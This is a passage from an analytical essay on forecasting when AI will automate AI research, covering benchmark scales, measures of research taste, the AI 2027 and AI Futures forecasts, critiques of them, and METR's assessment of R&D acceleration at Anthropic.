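An experiment at Anthropic had the opposite result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

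This is the best evidence here for the missing-signal view. Finding ways to make models more honest seems to require research taste, and agents outdid experienced people once they had a number to improve. But a measure can also let an agent succeed without taste. Suppose that an agent's ideas are mostly mediocre and each has only a 2% chance of beating the best human idea. If it tries 200 of them independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

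1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

A reliable measure then identifies the best method. A researcher with excellent taste might have found an equally good one in five attempts, and the final scores would not show the difference. Studies of automated research should therefore report the number of attempts along with the best result.

People had also decided which failures mattered and how to measure them before the agents started. A model can reduce a measured form of deception without detecting that the measure misses a more dangerous form, and the experiment did not require it to detect this. The result is therefore stronger evidence that AI can speed up well-defined research than that it can choose what to research.

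The experiments also differ in how much a failed attempt uses up. Agents working on small models could test ideas with few resources and discard the failures, much as in Greenblatt's software projects. In Epoch's task, each failure used up part of a limited budget, so deciding what to try first mattered much more. A model whose judgement improves slowly could therefore advance quickly in fields where experiments need few resources and remain weak in fields where they need many. Greenblatt makes a related point about AI companies, where using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human experts would require research taste as good as theirs. Greenblatt thought this was several years away at the rate of progress in early 2026.

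### A more direct test

All of these studies compare models that differ in many ways at once, or test a model at a single point in time. A developer could do better by saving versions of one model at several stages of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The versions would have the same size and pretraining, so neither could explain a difference between them. Researchers could compare the versions' research plans, diagnoses of failed experiments and choices between proposals without knowing which version had produced which answer.

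If judgement improved steadily along with checkable skills, that would be strong evidence of a shared ability. If it barely changed, the developer could train the final version on a judgement signal in one field, such as predicting the results of unpublished biology experiments, and test it in both that field and another. A large gain in biology would support the missing-signal view, as long as independent experts also preferred the model's decisions. Whether the gain extended to a field such as economics would show how many separate signals developers might need.

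A sudden jump in judgement would be much easier to detect than slow improvement. Detecting a rise in agreement with experts from 50% to 65% would take about 170 independent comparisons per version, or roughly a month of one expert's work at the rate of TASTE's ratings. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take 1,500.

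## Turning scores into a rate of progress

No model can score more than 100% on a benchmark, so gains in score have to shrink near the top, however fast the models' ability improves. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gains are 23 points, then 15, then 7, but this alone doesn't show that ability is improving more slowly.

Statisticians often avoid this limit by using odds (the number of right answers for each wrong one) or log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), neither of which has an upper limit.

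| Score | Log-odds (rounded) | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 73% | 1 | 2.7 |
| 88% | 2 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 3 | 19 |

Progress is steady on the log-odds scale and accelerating in the last column. The data don't determine which scale is right. The last model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the one before it, which matters a great deal if the model works unattended and much less if a person checks every answer.

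All three scales put the models in the same order. A ranking scale shows only that order, like finishing positions in a race, where first and second place might be a hundredth of a second or a full minute apart. That is enough to say which model is better. On an equal-step scale, such as the runners' times in seconds, equal differences mean equal amounts of whatever the scale measures. A forecaster needs an equal-step scale to make claims about speed or acceleration, because these compare the sizes of steps. To call one model twice as capable as another, the forecaster also needs a true zero.

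### The case against every scale

Some critics argue that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. They distinguish the link between a test score and skill at that kind of question from the link between that skill and the ability people care about. Loose links are good enough for ranking, but comparing the sizes of improvements requires both links to be almost exact. For example, typing speed has equal steps in words per minute, and a faster typist probably makes a slightly better secretary. But going from 40 to 80 words per minute doesn't necessarily improve a secretary twice as much as going from 40 to 60.

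Win rates have the same weakness. Suppose two proofreaders both catch almost every error, but one wins nine contests out of ten by catching one more comma error. Few editors would call that proofreader nine times better, even though the odds of winning are nine to one.

An earlier, narrower version of the criticism concerned benchmarks made up of assorted tasks. A designer might include 60 similar problems that all become solvable once a model learns one skill, and the resulting jump in the score would be a poor measure of the size of the advance. That version came with a recommendation to track specific milestones, and with more trust in measures that have natural units, such as hours of human work. According to the broader argument, natural units don't solve the problem, because hours may not be proportional to ability either.

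The broader argument is convincing about capability in general, but many forecasts don't need such a general scale. Someone who wants to know when models will finish month-long software projects needs a scale of project length, which can be measured in hours. The difficulty returns when the forecaster treats a doubling in hours as a doubling in intelligence.

### Item-response scales

Psychologists developed item response theory to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. An extra unit of ability therefore adds one unit of log-odds on every question. If the questions had difficulty 0, the four models above would have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

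The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index can track progress long after models have reached the top of any one benchmark. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, and the current version sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI nevertheless describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and a steeper slope means faster progress.

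The index's rankings hold up well. *Messier* (2026) built a Rasch scale from results on individual tasks, and its ordering of 74 models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the index. The equal steps are harder to defend, because they come from the formula. Let A = e^C for each model's capability C, and B = e^D for each benchmark's difficulty D. The index's formula then has two equivalent forms:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) = 1 / (1 + (B/A)^α)

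Both forms predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no number of benchmark results could establish whether C or A is the true scale of ability. If C rises steadily, A grows exponentially.

The second form is also METR's formula for the time horizon, where A is the horizon and B is the task length. The two measures use different data, but Ho and colleagues found a close linear relationship between the index and the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The index rises by 0.55 of its original units a year, which corresponds to horizons growing between seven- and eightfold. The two measures largely show the same trend, but progress looks steady on a chart of the index and explosive on a chart of horizons because the scales differ.

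A measured change of slope also depends on the scale and the choice of tests. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that progress on METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Around that time, test-makers introduced many new benchmarks of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which suited the new reasoning models. If those benchmarks separated strong models more finely than older ones, the tests may have caused part of the measured acceleration. The index has a steepness term, α, to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

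Statistical noise can also look like acceleration. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. The estimated speedup also depends on when the acceleration is assumed to have started. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which use the company's own version of the index. Growth sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it came at Opus 4.6, the next version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the high end.

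The index also doesn't mark the point at which a model becomes good enough for a job. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models attempted real tasks from the institute's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

### Human working time

Treating each extra hour of time horizon as an equal gain in ability leads to strange conclusions, even though hours are a familiar unit with equal steps and a true zero. On the estimates given earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 14.5. If ability were proportional to hours, that single upgrade would have been about twice as large as all the progress in AI before it.

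Most forecasters avoid this by making another assumption, that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step. The time people need seems to grow roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them. If so, steady growth in ability could produce exponential growth in horizons. But doublings may not be equal steps for models, since Fithian's reanalysis found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

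### Money

Money also has natural units, and it can combine the costs of labour, AI use and experiments. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of spending at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to do better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

To draw the human curve for the NanoGPT speedrun, METR interviewed two leading contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussions. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

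To measure the agents' curves, METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on AI use and computing, starting from the speedrun's 78th record. Staff then reran the claimed improvements many times to remove lucky results. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, which would buy about a 1.3% improvement from a person. These results depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
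|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR expects the relative positions of models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts, but the two models swap places under the lowest assumed cost. The true human cost could easily be higher than $2,500, because METR's figure leaves out the roughly 500 hours that one contributor estimated spending over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

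The measure also stops working once an agent does better than people at every budget, because the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR suggests that researchers could then report what each further 1% costs when an agent does the work.

Measuring tasks in money rather than hours is still useful for checking whether models manage longer tasks only because developers spend more on each attempt. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have become longer.

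### Why judgement is hardest to put on a scale

An experienced editor may need only a minute to see that a manuscript will not work. Measured by human time, this would be an easier task than fixing a small software bug. Counting the 20 years the editor spent learning to do it, or about 40,000 working hours, would make the task 2.4 million times longer, a difference of 21 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the choice between the two figures moves the forecast by more than six years. Neither figure measures how hard the decision is for a model, which may have read more manuscripts than any editor.

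Preference tests don't rely on human time, but they leave little room to measure progress. On TASTE, only 27 points separate guessing (50%) from the estimated human score (77%). Fable 5 scored 60%, give or take 10 points, so it could be anywhere from the bottom of that range to about three quarters of the way up. With errors this large, a forecaster could not tell steady improvement from rapid acceleration.

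Even with a precise score, we wouldn't know how much each point is worth. Suppose a model's advice raises a funder's rate of choosing the better of two proposals from 60% to 65%. Over 100 decisions, the funder makes five more good choices. Those choices add $50,000 in total if the better proposal is typically worth $10,000 more than the other, but $50 million if it is typically worth $10 million more. In research, a few projects may produce most of the value, and the value of the model's advice would then depend almost entirely on whether it recognises those few.

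*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives part of research taste a natural unit. The benchmark has eight machine-learning problems, each with a numerical score. The model under test chooses the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments on one processor for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each problem was the standard for that problem.

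Two multipliers measure the models' taste. The compute multiplier compares how much processor time a model and the expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2. The performance multiplier scores the model's final result on a scale where a naive solution is 0 and the expert's is 1. In a separate test, the models predicted the scores of experiments.

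| Measure | Progress |
|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | Doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and every 3 months since |
| Performance multiplier | Doubled every 14.6 months throughout |
| Error in predicting an experiment's score | Fell slowly, by about 0.05 a year, from a starting point near 0.6 towards a minimum of at least 0.2 |

The two multipliers come from the same runs, but one shows a dramatic acceleration and the other shows no statistically significant acceleration. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert reaches 25% of the final score after one hour, 50% after two hours and 100% after 40. A model that improves from 25% to 50% doubles both multipliers. When it then improves from 50% to 100%, its performance multiplier doubles again, but its compute multiplier rises twentyfold, because the expert took 20 times as long to reach 100% as to reach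 50%.

The compute multiplier is more relevant for forecasting how quickly a company with limited computing power can do research, and the performance multiplier for forecasting how good its results will be within a fixed budget. Opus 5.5, the best model tested, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was already more efficient than the best experts on these problems. It also cost only about a thirtieth as much as an expert's attempt did on average.

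But these units can be calculated only after someone has chosen the problems and decided how to score the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell to 49% and 40% of their normal values. The similarity of the falls is weak evidence of a level gap, but neither fall was statistically significant with so few problems. The benchmark does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, and there is no expert score for that choice that a model could try to reach in less time.

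## How forecasting models treat what benchmarks miss

Anyone who predicts when AI will take over AI research has to assume something about research taste, even though no benchmark measures it well. Some forecasters leave taste out, some allow for it by requiring a higher level of coding ability, and some give it a separate value, which has mostly come from their intuition.

### Choosing a longer target

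The simplest forecast extends the time-horizon trend until it reaches a target. If the horizon is now H₀, the target is H and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(H / H₀)

This formula has no term for judgement. A forecaster who thinks METR's tasks leave out something important can allow for it only by choosing a longer target.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. It was written for AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. The forecast starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of about 4.5 months.

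Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, as timed by the best engineers, but ten years on METR's tasks. The longer figure allows for the messiness of real work and the slower people in METR's comparison group. This 20-fold increase adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months. Jurkovic set the target on METR's tasks at only a month and a half, which would make the date about 28 months earlier than Lifland's. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, a range that would take more than five years to cross at the same doubling rate.

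Forecasters still set the target by intuition. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters behind AI 2027, cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were unsure which horizon would mean full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

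They prefer to replace it with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. Coding uplift comes from real engineering, so it includes some of what a time horizon misses. But it is hard to measure accurately, and it covers writing code better than deciding which experiments are worth coding.

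### Adding time for each gap

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, "benchmarks and gaps", treats the missing abilities separately instead of combining them in one target. They began with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering problems that a program can score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and predicted that models would reach roughly the level of the best human in 2026. Then they listed what such a model would still be unable to do and estimated how many months of progress it would take to close each gap.

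The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates. The table gives each forecaster's central estimate in months, at the 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
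| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed and a low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, although a sum of medians is not exactly the median of the total. The method assumes that models close the gaps one after another and that AI increasingly speeds up the work. It gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

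The third gap is the closest to judgement, and the estimates for it differ by a factor of six. Lifland began with how much models benefited on RE-Bench from making several attempts and keeping the one with the best score, which is impossible without a scorer. He guessed that removing this advantage would cost 1 to 18 months, and that this was 5% to 50% of the way to work that is very hard to evaluate. He also guessed that closing the earlier gaps would leave only 10% to 50% of this one. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives

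√(1 × 18) × √(2 × 20) × √(0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 6 months

The calculation is careful, but all three of its inputs are guesses. Lifland accordingly gave an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months.

Jurkovic's estimate of three months is shorter than the calculations behind it suggest. One approach gave 12 to 24 months, though earlier progress might already have covered half of that. Another, based on METR's messiness ratings, put performance on messier tasks 7 to 15 months behind performance on cleaner ones. Jurkovic thought that training on checkable tasks might carry over well to vaguer work, which would justify a lower number, but this is the point in dispute. FutureSearch was more pessimistic, partly because AI agents had consulted RE-Bench's scorer 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

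The last row is meant to allow for gaps nobody has thought of. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* argued that forecasters have repeatedly discovered new gaps after AI closed the original ones, because people have poor intuitions about which abilities a task requires. Someone replied that earlier benchmarks had been much further from real coding, but agreed that the history deserved attention. An allowance of three to six months seems small if the list of gaps is unreliable. Listing the gaps still has an advantage over setting a longer target, because readers can see which estimate they disagree with and change it.

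### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of these models came from titotal, a pseudonymous writer who examined both the text and the code. One objection concerned the assumption that horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In that case, each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

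4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The table, which leaves out any speed-up from AI's own contribution to research, shows that the starting length has little effect on when models reach Lifland's ten-year target.

| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
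|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

Making the starting model 900 times worse delays the second forecast by only five months. This is a strong objection, since a forecast based on current ability should depend on it. Lifland answered that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting horizon should also lower the chance of such rapid growth. The May 2025 revision made this chance rise as horizons lengthen, which moved the horizon model's median back by five months.

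titotal also objected that the models' curves fitted past data poorly, and that the fitted RE-Bench curve did not determine the date in the simulation, because the forecasters entered their own ranges instead. The authors accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. They defended publishing the least bad model available, because it shows where a forecast comes from and lets others improve it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the scrutiny but thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

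The authors' defence is reasonable as long as readers don't mistake a detailed simulation for detailed evidence. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that their forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They also reported a bug that had exaggerated the help from early AI systems and changed the median by about nine months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Later data raised this to about 75%. Because these grades cover only what could be measured, they provide little evidence about whether the estimates for vague work were right.

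### Giving research taste its own value

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier models and has separate milestones for coding and research taste. An "automated coder" can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a "superhuman AI researcher" also matches the best human researcher's taste. The model defines taste as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them, and measures it by the value a company gets from each experiment. An AI with twice the taste of another would learn as much from 100 experiments as the other would from 200.

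The model assumes that taste rises with effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by a fixed number of standard deviations on the scale of human researchers. An exponential function then converts this position into value per experiment. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run, and software efficiency, S, grows at a rate of

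growth rate = research effort / S^β

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the number of experiments and the amount of hardware stay fixed, taste rises in proportion to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β). Progress speeds up if m is greater than β, because taste then improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise it slows down.

Two numbers therefore matter most: how good an AI's taste is when it automates coding, and how fast taste improves after that. The AI Futures Project based the second on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. This is a sensible starting point without a long record of measured taste, but it assumes that taste improves like the abilities people chose to measure. If Greenblatt is right that judgement improves mainly through pretraining, taste could improve much more slowly.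 Kokotajlo was also uneasy about the first number, since the model's link between a time horizon and skill at choosing experiments is a guess.

The forecast is very sensitive to how fast taste improves. With median settings, and with improvements in taste as the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. In the simplified equation above, halving the speed of improvement would make each doubling take nearly three times as long as the last, while doubling it would make each one take about three quarters as long as the last, so progress would accelerate. In the full model, growing computing power and better coding reduce these differences.

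In 38% of the project's simulations, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as the AI 2027 forecast assumed. The project attributes most of the change since AI 2027 to a lower estimate of how quickly taste improves. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 months under the new one.

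Changes to the model have sometimes moved forecasts more than new evidence has. The December version put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Lifland then moved his personal median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes he had not found. Forecasters can also account for unmeasured abilities in this kind of adjustment, which follows no formula.

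In February 2026 Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, published a simpler model with eight parameters instead of 33. It does not separate taste from engineering, and centres on f, the share of all AI research work that AI has automated. The speed-up in labour approaches 1 / (1 − f), so automating 90% of the work makes researchers ten times as productive, and automating 99% makes them 100 times as productive. Kwa assumed that f never quite reaches 100%, and the model's median date for passing 99% was late 2032.

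In Kwa's model, weak judgement would appear as work that AI has not automated. If judgement made up 30% of research work and AI could do everything else instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.3-fold. This approach avoids rating judgement on a scale, but it still requires an estimate of how much of the work depends on judgement. The model also cannot represent an AI whose judgement is far better than any human's, so it is better suited to predicting when automation arrives than what happens afterwards.

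### METR's study of Anthropic

Measuring a company's actual rate of progress can avoid some of these guesses. If AI is speeding up research, the company's models should improve faster, whichever abilities are responsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data, including results from unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

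The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores had risen before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

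Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because faster work by individuals doesn't necessarily make the whole company faster if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

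Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. If, for example, progress became 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks but did not speed up on judgement, and the two count equally, the overall rate would be only 1.45 times what it was. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow. If normal progress was 25% faster than in the comparison period, progress on well-specified tasks would be only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. METR also said its figure might be too low as a guide to the future, because automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further.

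Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

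The study is still better evidence of acceleration than a public benchmark trend, because METR saw how the company worked and could look for other explanations. It is much weaker evidence that AI has acquired research taste. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, according to a passage of the study quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems). A company could get twice as much done by giving good researchers very fast assistants, while the researchers still chose the experiments.

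### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR published the study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and named the study as their biggest single reason. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

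| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in staff's own estimates of AI's help | Mid-2028 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

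The methods are less independent than the number of rows suggests, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. An error in either could affect several dates. Even in the extrapolation of taste, the rate of improvement is based on the general pace of progress rather than on a series of taste measurements.

The last row depends on the forecasters' estimate that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. The main inputs roughly reproduce this figure, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7. But the same calculation gives about 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was causing a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, an acceleration at least that large had less than a 4% chance, so the February date comes from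 combinations of assumptions that all the forecasters had recently considered unlikely.

In the typical one of those simulations, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, though nobody measured this. The filtered model gives a date five to seven months earlier than the extrapolation of taste, both because of this inferred level and because it allows for further automation. METR's estimate could be correct and the inferred level still wrong if very fast coding produced most of the acceleration. When the simulations also had to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

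Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They listed possible reasons why their previous model had been wrong, but called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm explanation. Without one, it is hard to know whether they should raise their estimate of AI's taste, their estimate of its usefulness for coding, or neither.

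Others took the evidence seriously but drew a weaker conclusion. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected to AI Futures forecasts built on METR's horizons. His evidence is about what agents can do alone, so it does not rule out METR's finding, which is mostly about AI that assists people.

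### Starting from the task

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, proposed a different starting point in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2025). Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers can easily do some things that people find hard, such as arithmetic, but do poorly at things a small child can do, such as walking across a cluttered room. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas arithmetic is recent and people do it very inefficiently. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

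Erdil asks how hard a task really is and what signals developers have for training a model to do it, instead of extrapolating current scores. Models should learn to code early, because coding is a recent human skill with a huge amount of published code and many automatic tests. They should learn to run a small company later, because a manager has to read people's intentions and keep a plan coherent for months, and there are few complete records of good management to learn from.

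Unlike adding gaps to a benchmark, this approach lets a forecaster predict each ability separately, without assuming that an AI with excellent coding scores is most of the way to good management. It also suggests what could change the forecast, such as an inexpensive new way to reward good decisions.

Erdil's approach gives no clear date for when AI will acquire research taste. Evolution did not prepare anyone to choose machine-learning experiments, which suggests that the task might be easier for a machine than it feels to us. But published papers rarely record the ideas that researchers rejected, and checking a choice can take a lot of resources. The estimates of difficulty also come from human judgement, as the lengths of the gaps did.

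Ignoring current scores also discards useful evidence. Kinniment and colleagues found that models now match skilled people at coding, which should affect any forecast of how quickly AI companies can run experiments. A forecaster could use Erdil's questions to decide which abilities need separate estimates, and use scores to estimate the rate of progress only for abilities that have good tests.

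## Putting the uncertainty into a forecast

A forecaster can combine good tests of some abilities with rough guesses about the others in six steps: (1) list the abilities the outcome needs, (2) mark which have good tests, (3) state how strongly progress on the tested abilities predicts progress on the rest, (4) model level gaps and rate gaps separately, (5) weight the scenarios, and (6) report which assumptions drive the result. The worked example below follows these steps. Its inputs are close to recent measurements, but its target and weights are illustrative, so its dates are not predictions.

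### Naming the abilities

Suppose the question is when AI agents working without human help will complete half of the real research projects that would take a skilled person 2,048 hours, or about a year of work. If the question were vaguer, such as when AI will be able to do research, two forecasters could agree on what every model can do and still give different dates.

OpenAI uses a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases of AI research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The phases also work as a list of the abilities a year-long project needs.

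| Phase | Best evidence about current models | Quality of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research directions | Experts' preferences between proposals, as in TASTE | Poor |
| Designing approaches | The eight machine-learning problems in TasteVal | Partial |
| Building code and datasets | METR's software tasks | Good |
| Running experiments | OpenAI's success rates for launching and monitoring training runs | Partial |
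| Analysing results | OpenAI's success rates, as judged by an AI classifier | Poor |
| Communicating findings | OpenAI's success rates, as judged by an AI classifier | Poor |

Only one phase of a project has a good test, and a project can fail at any phase. Data on how people use agents should not fill the gaps in the table, because it doesn't necessarily show what agents can do. OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning, for example, but researchers may prefer to do that part themselves.

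### From a benchmark horizon to real work

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 32 hours on checkable tasks, slightly above the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Getting from 32 to 2,048 hours takes six doublings, or about 22 months. This forecast would need no further adjustment if agents did as well on real projects as on benchmark tasks.

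To allow for the two kinds of gap, let L be the current level gap and d the number of months in which the horizon on real work doubles. The wait is then

d × [log₂(2,048 / 32) + log₂(L)]

A level gap of 32 means that agents with a 32-hour horizon on the benchmark can handle only about one hour of real work. Naam found a gap of about this size at 80% success, and roughly half that at 50%. If the gap stays constant, it adds five doublings, for a total of 11. At 3.6 months per doubling, the wait becomes about 40 months.

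If there is also a rate gap, and the horizon on real work doubles only every nine months, the 11 doublings take 99 months. A nine-month doubling time is within the range of 7 to 11 months that follows from Greenblatt's guess about pretraining.

| | Real work doubles every 3.6 months | Real work doubles every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| No level gap | 22 months | 54 months |
| 32-fold level gap | 40 months | 99 months |

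The rate gap matters more in this example, adding 32 months on its own, while the level gap adds 18. A constant level gap would have to be 512-fold to cause as much delay as the rate gap. Together, the two gaps add more than the sum of their separate delays, because each doubling that the level gap adds takes nine months instead of 3.6. When the benchmark horizon reached 2,048 hours, the horizon on real work would still be only about five hours, and the gap would have grown from 32-fold to almost 400-fold.

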